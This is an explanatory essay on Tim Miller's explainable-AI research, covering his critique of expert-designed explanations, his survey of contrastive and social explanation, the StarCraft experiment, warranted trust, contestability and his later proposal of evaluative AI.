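# Tim Miller's research on explainable AI, from Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics to Queensland

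## Explainable AI, and why Miller thought it was going wrong

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers tried to make expert systems (programs that apply knowledge written down by human specialists) explain their advice. Interest revived in the 2010s, and in 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, called for proposals on the subject.

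Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, entered the field after its revival. He thought AI researchers were building explanations for themselves, and that these would be of little use to the people affected by a machine's output. He proposed starting from what psychologists and philosophers already knew about how people explain things to each other.

### Why learned models are hard to read

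The older programs were at least readable to their builders. Vered and Miller (2018) point out in *What were you thinking?* that a researcher could trace a piece of advice back to the reasons for it, much as a software engineer debugs ordinary code.

A training procedure derives a machine-learned model from data, so nobody writes the model directly. In a deep neural network, the type behind most recent AI, the procedure also forms intermediate quantities, each a combination of many others and none with a name that a person would recognise. In *Explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2019 chapter for general readers, Miller writes that experts can understand the algorithm and build it, yet often cannot say why it turned down a particular applicant. The number of variables makes this worse, because a program can easily combine a million, while a person looking for a reason can consider only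 about five to seven at once.

Researchers have two ways around the problem. They can build a model that is simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, where the user follows the branches down to the output. Or they can keep the opaque model and run a second procedure on it afterwards to produce a post-hoc explanation. In an invented hiring example from Miller's chapter, one such procedure makes a hundred copies of a CV that differ only in the name of the university and puts them all through the model. If the outcome never changes, the university did not matter for this applicant. A related procedure looks for a similar CV that would have had a different outcome. In the example, it starts from a rejected woman's CV, removes her volunteering for women's technology groups and changes her hobby from gymnastics to chess, and the recruiters decide against using the tool.

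A readable model is its own explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is a separate, simpler account that can be wrong. Miller acknowledged in 2019 that existing post-hoc methods sometimes gave plainly wrong explanations. He also reported the common view that making a model readable often reduces its accuracy, but an opinion piece, *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, argues that readable models can match opaque ones on tabular data. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's warning that even a transparent model may stop being interpretable once it is too large for a person to hold in mind.

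### Relying on a machine too much, or too little

The practical reason to want explanations is that people misjudge when to believe a machine. Suppose a driver's navigation app routes her down a street that closed last week, and she follows it right up to the barrier. This is over-reliance, which means following a machine's answer when it is wrong. The next day the app routes her off the motorway, but she has driven that motorway for ten years, so she stays on it and spends an hour behind a crash. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting a machine's answer when it is right. A one-line reason on the screen ("crash ahead") would probably have saved her the hour.

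Miller's chapter uses an example to show why even an accurate model should be able to explain its decisions. If one person in a million needs a certain operation, and a model with 99% accuracy screens a million people, it will wrongly mark about 10,000 of them for surgery. A specialist who can check the model's reasons might catch the errors, but one who can't may ignore the model altogether. According to Miller, doctors ignored early expert systems that were very good at medical diagnosis because only the systems' engineers could follow the reasoning.

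Explanations can also mislead, and Miller invented a case to show how. An air traffic controller gets an alert that two flights will pass too close. The explanation gives a vertical gap of 350 metres, which the controller knows is enough, so the controller dismisses the alert. Ninety seconds later, a new alert gives the gap as 230 metres. One of the aircraft had been climbing, but the explanation had to be brief and left that out. Miller concedes that no real system would omit this. Still, any explanation short enough to use leaves something out, and here the information it did give led the controller to reject a correct alert.

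### Miller at Melbourne, and the centre he co-directed

Miller worked in other areas of computer science before he turned to explanation. He took his doctorate at the University of Queensland, and his early papers are about software testing. A bibliographic database entry, *Tim Miller*, lists him at the University of Liverpool from 2004 to 2007 and at Melbourne from 2008 to 2023. At Melbourne, before 2017, he worked on software agents, automated planning, and how to design software around what its users feel. The University of Queensland's profile, *Professor Tim Miller*, lists a 2015 paper that takes this approach to emergency systems. So he had already spent some years asking what users, rather than programmers, want from software.

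Miller describes himself on his web page as founding co-director of the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) at the University of Melbourne. Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, gave the launch address, *AI on my device, not in the cloud*, on 30 March 2020. In its announcement, *New centre to address AI and digital ethics*, the university named Miller co-director for computing and Jeannie Paterson, a consumer protection specialist, co-director for law.

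According to Melbourne Law School's *From education to precision use, AI Centre eyes next five years*, the law school and the engineering faculty founded the centre together, with other faculties as members. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2020), in *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?*, examined the ethics of online exam supervision software, which had spread with the pandemic. Simon Coghlan is a philosopher, Miller a computer scientist and Paterson a legal scholar. The University of Melbourne's *Autonomy and AI* describes the centre's research stream on explainable AI and accountability, which had doctoral students in both computing and law. Henrietta Lyons, in computing, studied how to design AI systems so that people can contest their decisions, and Vivi Tan, in law, studied online resolution of consumer disputes.

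Miller did the work that made his name in explainable AI before his time at the centre. He and two colleagues posted the "inmates" paper in December 2017. His long survey of how people explain things appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in a journal in 2019. His explainable AI project was also based in the computing school's own laboratory and funded by the Australian Research Council, the Defence Science and Technology Group and Microsoft Research, according to the University of Melbourne's *Explainable artificial intelligence*. His work during the centre's years includes the exam software paper, studies from 2021 on of how people contest algorithmic decisions, and his 2023 proposal, which he named evaluative AI. He left for Queensland in 2023, and CAIDE's *People* page now lists Paterson as sole director.

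Miller kept making the older argument while he was co-director of the centre. He lectured under the title of the 2017 paper in a September 2020 talk, *Explainable AI*, and again in July 2021.

### The "inmates" paper

*Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) takes its title from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. Cooper blamed bad software on programmers making the design decisions instead of interaction designers, and so designing for people like themselves. Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg feared the same would happen with explanations. Howe worked in psychology and Sonenberg, like Miller, in computing. The three wrote the paper for a workshop on explainable AI at IJCAI, a large AI conference. They call the title tongue-in-cheek, but they were serious that letting the people who understand a model best decide what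 counts as a good explanation of it "is likely to result in failure in many cases".

Their argument starts from a remark by the psychologist Denis Hilton: "Someone explains something to someone." If that is right, an explanation is good or bad for a particular listener. An expert's satisfaction with an explanation is then weak evidence that it is good for the listener, because the expert already knows most of what the listener doesn't. Vered and Miller put it more bluntly a year later: "experts cannot judge what makes a good explanation for a non-expert".

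Miller's 2020 talk gives an example of how the most probable explanation can differ from the one people prefer. A patient has gained weight, feels tired and feels sick. One explanation is that she has stopped exercising (80% likely), has glandular fever (50%) and has a stomach virus (50%), and the other is that she is pregnant (15%), which would account for all three symptoms. If the three separate causes are independent, the chance of all of them together is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, so an engineer who ranks explanations by probability picks the three. Many listeners would pick pregnancy. In experiments cited in the 2017 paper, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people favour simple explanations more than their probability justifies.

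The example also shows a problem with Miller's position. An explanation that appeals to people because it is simple may persuade them of something less likely, which can lead to over-reliance. Miller and colleagues suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful where the main goal is to establish trust, but this doesn't settle what to do when the machine is not trustworthy.

They asked the field to base its explanations on social scientists' findings about explanation, and to test those explanations on people. They did not ask for a human experiment in every paper and accepted indirect tests, especially for early work.

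To see whether the field was doing either, Miller and colleagues examined the related papers that people had sent in at the request of the workshop's organisers. On 16 May 2017 the workshop's website listed 23, none of which Miller and colleagues had contributed. They excluded a review of the psychology by Lombrozo and five papers they judged to be off topic, which left 17. They scored each paper on its use of social science and on its testing. For social science, a paper got 1 if it cited research on how humans explain that was based on experiments with people, 2 if it also described an algorithm derived from such research, and otherwise 0. For testing, it got 1 if its own evaluation used data from human behaviour, and otherwise 0.

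| 17 on-topic papers | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of social science | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tested on people | 10 | 4 | – | 3 |

Five papers cited relevant social science (Miller and colleagues write that four did, but their table gives four papers a 1 and another a 2). Of the 14 papers that had something to test, four had tested it on people. The paper-by-paper scores in the appendix also show that no on-topic paper did both, which Miller and colleagues do not mention. Of the five that cited social science, three ran no tests on people and two had nothing to test. A 0 for social science did not mean that a paper was bad. One of the four papers that ran tests on people introduced LIME, now a standard post-hoc method. Miller and colleagues call that work remarkable, but they give it a 0 because the researchers had worked out what helps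 users through their own experiments.

A count this small supports only a modest claim, and the authors call it "merely illustrative". The list reached back to 1991 and contained whatever people chose to send in, so it didn't represent the field in 2017. The coders also had a hypothesis in mind. Even if the 14 papers had been a random sample, four out of 14 would fit a true share anywhere from about 12% to 55%. The only score of 2 is also questionable, because a 2 requires an algorithm and it went to a review article that the authors excused from the testing score for not presenting one. Their statement that serious human experiments "are not currently being undertaken" goes further than their own table, which has four. The count does show that papers people in the field had put forward as relevant mostly ignored the research on human explanation, but nobody measured whether the explanations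 in those papers were any good.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) modelled a larger count on the one from 2017. They found a human study in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they missed papers that described their tests on people in other words. They respond that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%. They also misreport the 2017 count, writing that none of the 23 papers included empirical testing. For comparison, they cite Nauta and colleagues' review of about 300 papers, in which one in five had tested with users. That figure is probably nearer the truth, and it is consistent with four out of 14. Citing the "inmates" paper seems to have changed little. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined by hand, 11 cited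 it, and five of those had no human study.

None of these counts tests the claim that experts explain badly to lay people. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, came much closer to testing it. They gave a model that grades diabetic eye disease from images of the eye to 194 graduate students, most of whom had some work, research or internship experience in data science. The students had about eight hours to write explanations, chiefly for the nurses who would run the screening and for the patients. The researchers judged that 88% of the results would make no sense to someone without machine-learning expertise. Almost half of the explanations of a single diagnosis highlighted parts of the image without describing what the highlighting meant. One student listed the raw numerical importance scores for the top row of pixels. In a follow-up round, the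 researchers based part of the grade on complying with a transparency policy that required plain language, but the explanations were about as hard for a lay reader as before. One participant objected that engineers "should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation".

Nahar and colleagues mention Cooper's book themselves, and their result is good evidence that developers, left to themselves, write explanations suited to other developers. However, researchers judged the explanations, with no nurses or patients on the panel, and the students could not consult medical staff as a real product team might. The experiment also did not compare these explanations with any based on psychology or philosophy, so it does not test Miller's proposed solution.

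## The 2019 survey of how people explain, and its reception

The "inmates" paper criticized AI researchers for ignoring the social sciences, and Miller's survey was meant to show them what they were missing. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and presented a smaller set that he considered current and relevant. The journal version (2019) runs to 38 pages. The survey deals with "everyday" explanation, meaning why a particular thing happened, and mostly leaves out scientific laws. It is partly advocacy, since Miller chose the material himself and had a case to make.

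Miller separates three senses of "explanation". Suppose a mechanic has a customer whose car won't start. Working out that the boot light stayed on and drained the battery is a cognitive process. The sentence "your boot light stayed on" is a product. Getting the customer to understand it, perhaps after a question or two, is a social process. Miller thought much of the recent work in XAI covered only causal attribution, which in this example is finding out why the car won't start.

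He also writes that when a program explains its own decision, the causes are certain and do not have to be inferred. That is true of a program that follows written rules, but not of a neural network whose decisions are explained post hoc.

### Why this rather than that?

Miller's best-known finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only what happened. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the asker has in mind the "foil". In one of his examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

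Psychological research fits the view that explanations are contrastive. People tend to ask why something happened when it surprises them, and the foil is what they expected instead. In an experiment by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon, some participants described robots and others explained why a robot belonged to its category. The first group mentioned more features, while the second picked out those that distinguished one category from another.

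Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods using five features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A full answer to "why is this a spider?" cites all five features. If the user asks "why a spider rather than a beetle?", the program can leave out the stinger, since neither animal has one. Four differences remain, but the program in Miller's dialogue mentions only the legs, because one difference is enough to rule out a beetle. When the alternative, or foil, is more similar, there are fewer differences to cite. Miller's 2021 slides ask why a picture shows a fly rather than a beetle, and the only difference in the table is that the fly has five eyes and the beetle has two. Lipton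 thought that in sensible contrastive questions, the fact and the foil usually share most of their history.

### Choosing among the causes

The survey's next finding is that people select a few causes and leave out the rest. Hilton drew the causal chain for a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, and it had over 20 events and 30 causes, which is more than anyone wants to hear.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used that story to find out which causes people pick. In one version, the victim, Mr Jones, drove home by an unusual route, and in the other he took his normal route but left early. Participants imagined being his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to undo whichever detail their version included, the unusual route or the early departure.

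People also favour deliberate acts. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues told participants about a Mr Bianchi, who gets home too late to save his wife. He had stopped at a bar, and three things outside his control had also delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly chose to undo the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

Miller suggests that explanation programs could use such preferences to decide what to mention, for instance by prioritising features that represent intentional acts. He acknowledges that these preferences are biases. Mr Bianchi chose to go to the bar, but that did not make it delay him any more than the traffic did, so a program that copied the preference could mislead people about what mattered most.

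### Probabilities

Miller titles the third finding "Probabilities probably don't matter", although he immediately adds that truth and likelihood do. He means that a statistic seldom satisfies someone who wants to know the cause. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about the same.

He also means that people don't always prefer the most likely explanation. His example of the patient who may be pregnant comes from an experiment by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall, who called her Cheryl. Participants preferred pregnancy to the combination of three separate causes. With the probabilities on Miller's slides, pregnancy is less likely than the combination, at 15% against 20%, though the 20% relies on the three causes being independent. If the stomach virus were less than 37.5% likely in a patient who had the other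 two, pregnancy would be more likely.

Read and Marcus-Newhall gave no probabilities, so their participants may have thought pregnancy was more likely. Lombrozo tested this with a similar patient. When she told participants how common each disease was, they still preferred the single cause, but less strongly. When she calculated the joint probability of the separate causes for them, the preference weakened again. This is a reason for an AI system to show the joint probability when a simple explanation competes with a more likely one.

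### Explanation as conversation

The last of the four findings is that explanations are social. Hilton argued that an explainer should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation: say what you believe to be true, say as much as needed and no more, stay relevant, and be clear.

Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people do this. Participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They chose causes they thought the listener did not know.

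Giving too much information can also weaken an explanation. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Irrelevant details about him pulled the predictions towards the middle in both cases. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the details had been picked at random, presumably because they no longer assumed that someone had a reason for mentioning them. A program that lists every factor in a decision could reduce the influence of the important ones in the same way.

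Some early systems treated explanation as a conversation. EDGE, which Alison Cawsey built around 1990, planned its explanations as a dialogue and recorded what the user seemed to know. Miller observed that newer XAI work had not yet matched it.

### A definition a program can use

Miller (2018) expressed Lipton's idea mathematically in *Contrastive Explanation*. He started from structural causal models, in which each variable's value either comes from outside the model or is calculated from other variables by an equation. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had used these models to define an actual cause. Roughly, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred had X taken some other value while chosen other variables kept their actual values, and no part of the cause is superfluous.

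Miller's contrastive cause is a pair, X = x and X = y, where X can be one variable or several. For a fact P and a foil Q, the pair must meet five conditions:

1. X = x is at least part of an actual cause of P.
2. Q did not happen.
3. Under some hypothetical change to the model, X = y would be at least part of an actual cause of Q.
4. Every variable in X has a different value in x and in y.
5. No larger set of variables meets conditions 1 to 4.

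Condition 4 is Lipton's requirement that the answer cite a difference. For "why a bee rather than a fly?", the definition gives two pairs from the table, a stinger versus no stinger and four wings versus two. A contrastive explanation must also suit the listener, who accepts that P happened and Q didn't but is unsure about the causes. It contains no more variables than necessary. If the program labels a seven-legged spider "unknown", the explanation for "unknown rather than spider" is that it has seven legs rather than eight.

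The philosopher Dennis Temple had argued that none of this was needed, because "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?". Miller replies with the bee example, in which someone who knows only that the insect has four wings can say why it is a bee rather than a fly, but not everything that made it a bee. He seems to me right about what the question asks for, though, as he admits, the table is so small that the number of wings is enough to work out the other features.

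Miller's definition of contrastive explanation had a fault that came from Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, illustrate it with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could start. If the listener has ruled nothing out, Halpern and Pearl's original definition gives no explanation, because it requires the listener to be certain of the fire beforehand. In other cases it adds irrelevant facts, such as "no match" in "lightning and no match". McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's version inherits these problems and makes them worse. They repair it by substituting newer definitions of ordinary explanation, while keeping the pairing of fact and foil.

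### The StarCraft experiment

Madumal, Miller and colleagues tested the approach on people in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019). Their program had learned to play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards they bring.

The researchers drew a graph by hand to show which variables affect which others, and through which actions. A regression procedure then estimated the size of each effect while the program trained. To answer "why did you do A?", the method follows the chain of effects from the action to the final reward and reports only the two ends. To answer "why not B?", it simulates the chain for B and reports how it differs from the chain for A. When the program was asked why it did not build barracks, the generated answer was that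 having more supply depots served the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

The 120 participants, recruited online, were split evenly between four conditions. They watched five clips of the game, and those in the explanation conditions could ask "why?" and "why not?" questions about the program's actions. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the program would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

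| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables, from an earlier method | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, abstract | 10.90 |

The abstract causal explanations beat no explanation (p = 0.006) and the earlier method (p = 0.034). The detailed ones did not differ significantly from any other condition. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so people without explanations had learned very little. The best explanations added 2.4 points, slightly more than the gain from turning one wrong prediction into a right one.

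Participants also rated the abstract causal explanations as more complete, more sufficiently detailed and more satisfying than those from the earlier method, but not significantly better for understanding. The paper's abstract lists trust among the improvements, but none of the differences in trust was significant. Madumal and colleagues wonder whether their program was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player", in which case the participants were right not to trust it more.

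This is decent evidence that short causal explanations help people predict what a program will do. It is weaker evidence that contrast helps, because no group received the same causal explanations without the foils.

### What other researchers took from the survey

Scinapse, an academic search index, listed 2,717 citations for *Explanation in artificial intelligence* in December 2025. McAreavey and Liu call the survey "seminal". Later papers also cite the StarCraft study. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes it as using cognitive science to explain what reinforcement learning programs do, and *CausalXRL* (2026), on explanation through causal graphs, cites it too.

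Researchers took up contrast and selection most readily, designing algorithms for them and testing them on users, with mixed results. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which contrastive explanations improved decisions in an emotion recognition task and another in which they did not bring people's trust into line with how trustworthy the AI was. It also cites work on selection in which users relied less on the AI's mistakes when they could influence what the explanation included.

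The conversational side has had less effect. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies. They report that interest in interactive explanations is growing, but that most explanations are still static and researchers have no agreed definition of explainability. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, repeat against current research the "inmates" charge made eight years earlier, that researchers' interests drive the field more than users' needs.

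### Do all why-questions have a foil?

Another criticism, which came later with evaluative AI, is that a contrastive explanation only justifies the answer the machine has already given. An older objection is that some questions have no foil. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber argue that people often ask plain "why?" questions out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world. They say a good answer to such a question follows the causal chain without gaps. Miller reports this view but still writes that an explanation is "always" contrastive.

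Miller could reply that a program can supply a foil by comparing the case with a normal one. If a patient asks why a system diagnosed glaucoma, it can compare her with typical people who do not have the disease. That would probably satisfy a worried patient, but no choice of foil would help an engineer who wants to know how the system reaches any diagnosis. Miller's own dialogue about the spider includes the question "How do you know that spiders have eight legs?", which has no obvious foil but gets a good answer about the training data.

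So "always" is too strong. The narrower claim is better supported: people who are surprised by an outcome want to know why they didn't get the one they expected. This applies to most people who have just been refused something.

### Explanations that convince and are wrong

A more serious objection is that people may like an explanation that misdescribes the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model did, and plausible if it convinces people. The survey is mostly about plausibility. Miller noticed the danger, but his remark on it is uncomfortable to read now. He writes that if the aim is to win someone's trust, persuading them "could in some case be considered more important than actually transferring the true cause". He even allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it gets people to act in some positive way.

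Elsewhere Miller says that a good explanation must be true, though truth alone is not enough, and Grice's rules forbid saying what you believe to be false. I think the survey is best read with truth as a fixed requirement, so a program should first find the true causes and only then use human preferences to choose among them.

An explanation can mislead even when it is true, contrastive and selective. Martens and colleagues give the invented case of a bank that tells a rejected applicant that a higher income, a longer time in the job and a smaller loan would have changed the outcome. The bank leaves out that being a man would also have changed it. Their other, simpler example is an explanation that cites job stability when the model never used it.

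Miller's formal definition rules out the second case, because condition 1 requires a real cause in the model. But this only helps if the causal model is accurate. Madumal and colleagues tested theirs by having it predict the program's next action. It was right up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but at best 56.9% for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method could not handle. An explanation of the walker could therefore have a fact, a foil and a short, satisfying answer, and still be wrong about why it moved.

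The survey describes work by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations of song recommendations. Complete but partly wrong explanations improved people's understanding more than correct but incomplete ones, although they reduced trust. Explanations that were both correct and complete worked best but required more effort. This fits poorly with the advice to give one or two causes.

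### One style for everyone

Ahn and colleagues directly tested whether people prefer short contrastive answers. They analysed responses from 698 US adults, who each read one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six styles of explanation. Overall, the complete explanation, which listed all the causes, ranked highest on every measure, including trust and understandability.

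The results differed between scenarios, however. For a journey that would take 20 minutes longer than usual, a comparison with the driver's normal trip did about as well as the complete explanation. For a diagnosis of high heart risk, a comparison with someone who was not at risk also did about as well. For the refused loan, the favourites were a comparison with a successful applicant and a statement of what would have got the loan approved.

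Ahn and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are not best in general, and the rankings support this. But the pattern also fits Miller's account better than their title suggests. A refused loan applicant has an obvious foil, getting the loan. Someone given a film recommendation may have none, and the researchers had to choose the comparison for them. The participants also saw all six styles side by side, so they could see what a short answer left out compared with the complete one.

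The study measured what people liked, not whether they understood the system or would make better decisions with it. Some of their reasons suggest why liking an explanation should not be treated as evidence of either. In 135 responses, people judged an explanation by whether it mentioned a factor they already thought important or unnecessary. One participant wrote "Income matters" about the loan, which reflects the participant's beliefs but does not show whether the model used income.

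## Trust, control and the proposal of evaluative AI, 2020 to 2023

People who like an explanation may come to trust the machine behind it, which helps them only if the machine is trustworthy. During his years at CAIDE, Miller studied what it means for a machine to be trustworthy and why people want some control over decisions that machines make about them. By 2023 he had concluded that explaining a machine's recommendation was often the wrong way to help someone decide, and proposed an alternative he called evaluative AI.

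### When trust is warranted

XAI researchers often gave trust as a reason for their work but seldom said what they meant by it. Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg proposed a definition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They start from trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. For AI, they replace A's interest with a "contract", meaning whatever the user counts on the model to do, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model if she thinks it is trustworthy and accepts the risk that it will fail her, so she cannot trust it in this sense unless she sees some risk.

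Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. The test is whether the user's trust would fall if the model became worse at keeping the contract. In one example, a user trusts a model's predictions because it has a polished interface. Worse predictions would not change the interface, so her trust is unwarranted, even if the predictions happen to be good. Distrust is warranted if it comes from the model's inability to keep the contract.

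This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, then handicap it or replace it with one that is always right, and measure their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Jacovi and Miller also argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing, because they have nothing to lose. By that standard, the trust ratings in the StarCraft study are hard to interpret, since the participants had no stake in whether the program played well.

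An explanation can make trust in a model warranted without improving the model. Suppose a credit model is right for half of all applicants, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that it is right for nine in ten salaried applicants and one in ten self-employed ones, a loan officer knows when to trust it. But she has to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions and have some idea of what good reasoning about credit looks like.

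So XAI should raise people's trust in models that deserve it and lower their trust in the rest. A study that shows only that explanations increased trust has not shown that they did any good. In his January 2024 slides, *Explainable AI is Dead! Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller equates unwarranted trust with over-reliance and unwarranted distrust with under-reliance. This convenient simplification doesn't cover the user who relies on a good model because its interface is polished and will go on relying on it if it gets worse.

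### Wanting a human reviewer

Miller also worked with Henrietta Lyons and Eduardo Velloso on the people affected by decisions, who may want a review if, for example, they are refused a loan. In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), the three analysed submissions on AI policy and found that the writers thought about contesting an algorithm's decision much as they would about contesting a person's. The writers stressed the need for human review, but few asked whether it would suit algorithmic decisions, given that existing procedures are meant to catch human errors and biases. In practice, it is also unclear whether a human reviewer could rely on the information that the algorithm had used.

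In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) asked why people generally want a human to review an algorithm's decision. They theorised that people want control over the process because it improves their chance of a favourable outcome, and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In an online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Interaction with the reviewer also mattered, because it gave people a chance to influence the reviewer and helped to ensure understanding.

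The theory predicts the first result, but people who like to be in control might also prefer human reviewers for another reason, such as a dislike of computers. If people want human reviewers because they hope to persuade them, their preference isn't evidence that human review corrects more mistakes, since an applicant who argues well may get a loan she can't repay.

Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports a survey in which participants chose an algorithm over a human 52.2% of the time, so people do not always reject algorithms. That survey was about who should make a decision, whereas Lyons and colleagues asked who should review it. Someone could reasonably want a quick decision from an algorithm and then a person to appeal to.

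Control is also central to evaluative AI, though Miller does not cite the contestability studies in that proposal. There, the person who needs control is the decision-maker, such as a doctor, who may want it for quite different reasons than a rejected applicant would.

### Explanations that people ignored

Miller proposed evaluative AI in response to evidence that explanations had done little to improve people's decisions. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites six studies in which explained recommendations had little effect on decision making, and three exceptions. One exception is an experiment on mushroom picking at a public art festival. Another is Miller's own StarCraft study, which is a doubtful example because it tested whether people could predict a program's actions rather than whether they made better decisions.

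Miller relies most on experiments with members of the general public by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022). According to Miller, explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, and the researchers thought that participants were not paying attention to the explanations. The researchers then tried three kinds of cognitive forcing, interface designs that make people think before they see the machine's answer. One design required participants to make their own decision first.

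Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance slightly, mainly because participants disregarded more of the incorrect recommendations, but it made no statistically significant difference to their performance. Rejecting bad advice ought to help, so either the effect was too small to detect or participants also rejected more good advice, which would mean some over-reliance had turned into under-reliance. Participants liked the forcing designs least, which Buçinca and colleagues attributed to people's reluctance to make a mental effort.

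Miller cites work by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people who did engage with explanations thought they understood them and became overconfident. Malin Eiband and colleagues found something similar even with explanations that contained no useful information.

Miller and his colleagues watched expert board gamers use an AI assistant that recommended moves. Many did not really engage with the recommendations, and adding explanations did not help because the players mostly ignored those too. Some players changed their behaviour when they did engage, but not enough to improve their decisions by a statistically significant amount.

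The board gamers matter to Miller's case because they were experts, while he admits that the experiments showing a lack of engagement mostly used ordinary participants with little at stake. But he describes the study in a single paragraph, without naming the game or saying how many people played. If the study was small, it could easily have missed a real improvement, so it is better evidence that experts ignore explanations than that explanations would not help them.

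### Bluster and Prudence

Miller explains his alternative by comparing two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence, who have both shown excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, and leaves the decision to you.

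Most decision support tools work like Bluster. Miller calls this recommendation-driven support, and his first complaint is that it takes control from the decision-maker, because the machine's answer determines which option gets discussed. Suppose a doctor suspects melanoma and the tool recommends another diagnosis. She can ask for a contrastive explanation of why it did not recommend melanoma, but this will only give her the evidence against melanoma, not the evidence for it. Cognitive forcing does not change this, since it only delays the recommendation.

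His second complaint is that recommendations do not fit the way people make decisions. Here he draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described abductive reasoning, the process of finding the hypothesis that best explains an observation. A mechanic with a car that won't start goes through Peirce's five steps:

1. She observes something that needs explaining.
2. She thinks of possible causes, such as a flat battery or an empty tank.
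3. She looks for evidence that supports or undermines each one, perhaps by trying the headlights.
4. She settles on the battery.
5. She reopens the question if the car still won't start with a new one.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues came to a similar view by studying expert decision makers. In their data/frame theory, a frame is a person's working idea of what is going on, and the data are her observations and inferences. She uses the frame to decide what to look for next, and what she finds may make her change it. Experts use intuition to arrive at a few likely frames and then examine them one at a time. Good experts look for evidence against a frame as well as for it.

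A doctor wants to know which disease would account for a patient's symptoms. When a tool gives her a recommendation with an explanation, she also has to work out why it made that recommendation. Miller wants tools to help with her original question by letting her choose a hypothesis, showing her the evidence for and against it, and letting her compare any two options, whether or not the tool recommends either. He calls this hypothesis-driven support, and evaluative AI is his framework for it.

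Some researchers blame fast, intuitive thinking for people's failure to use explanations, and conclude that tools should make people think more slowly. Miller objects that this would discard much of what experts know. He cites a study by Sylvain Coderre and colleagues in which intuition did significantly better than hypothetico-deductive reasoning at diagnosing gastroenterology cases. This result is awkward for him, because hypothetico-deductive reasoning means forming and testing hypotheses. He can reply that in Klein's account intuition supplies the hypotheses, but the study still suggests that an expert's first impression is sometimes better than a deliberate test.

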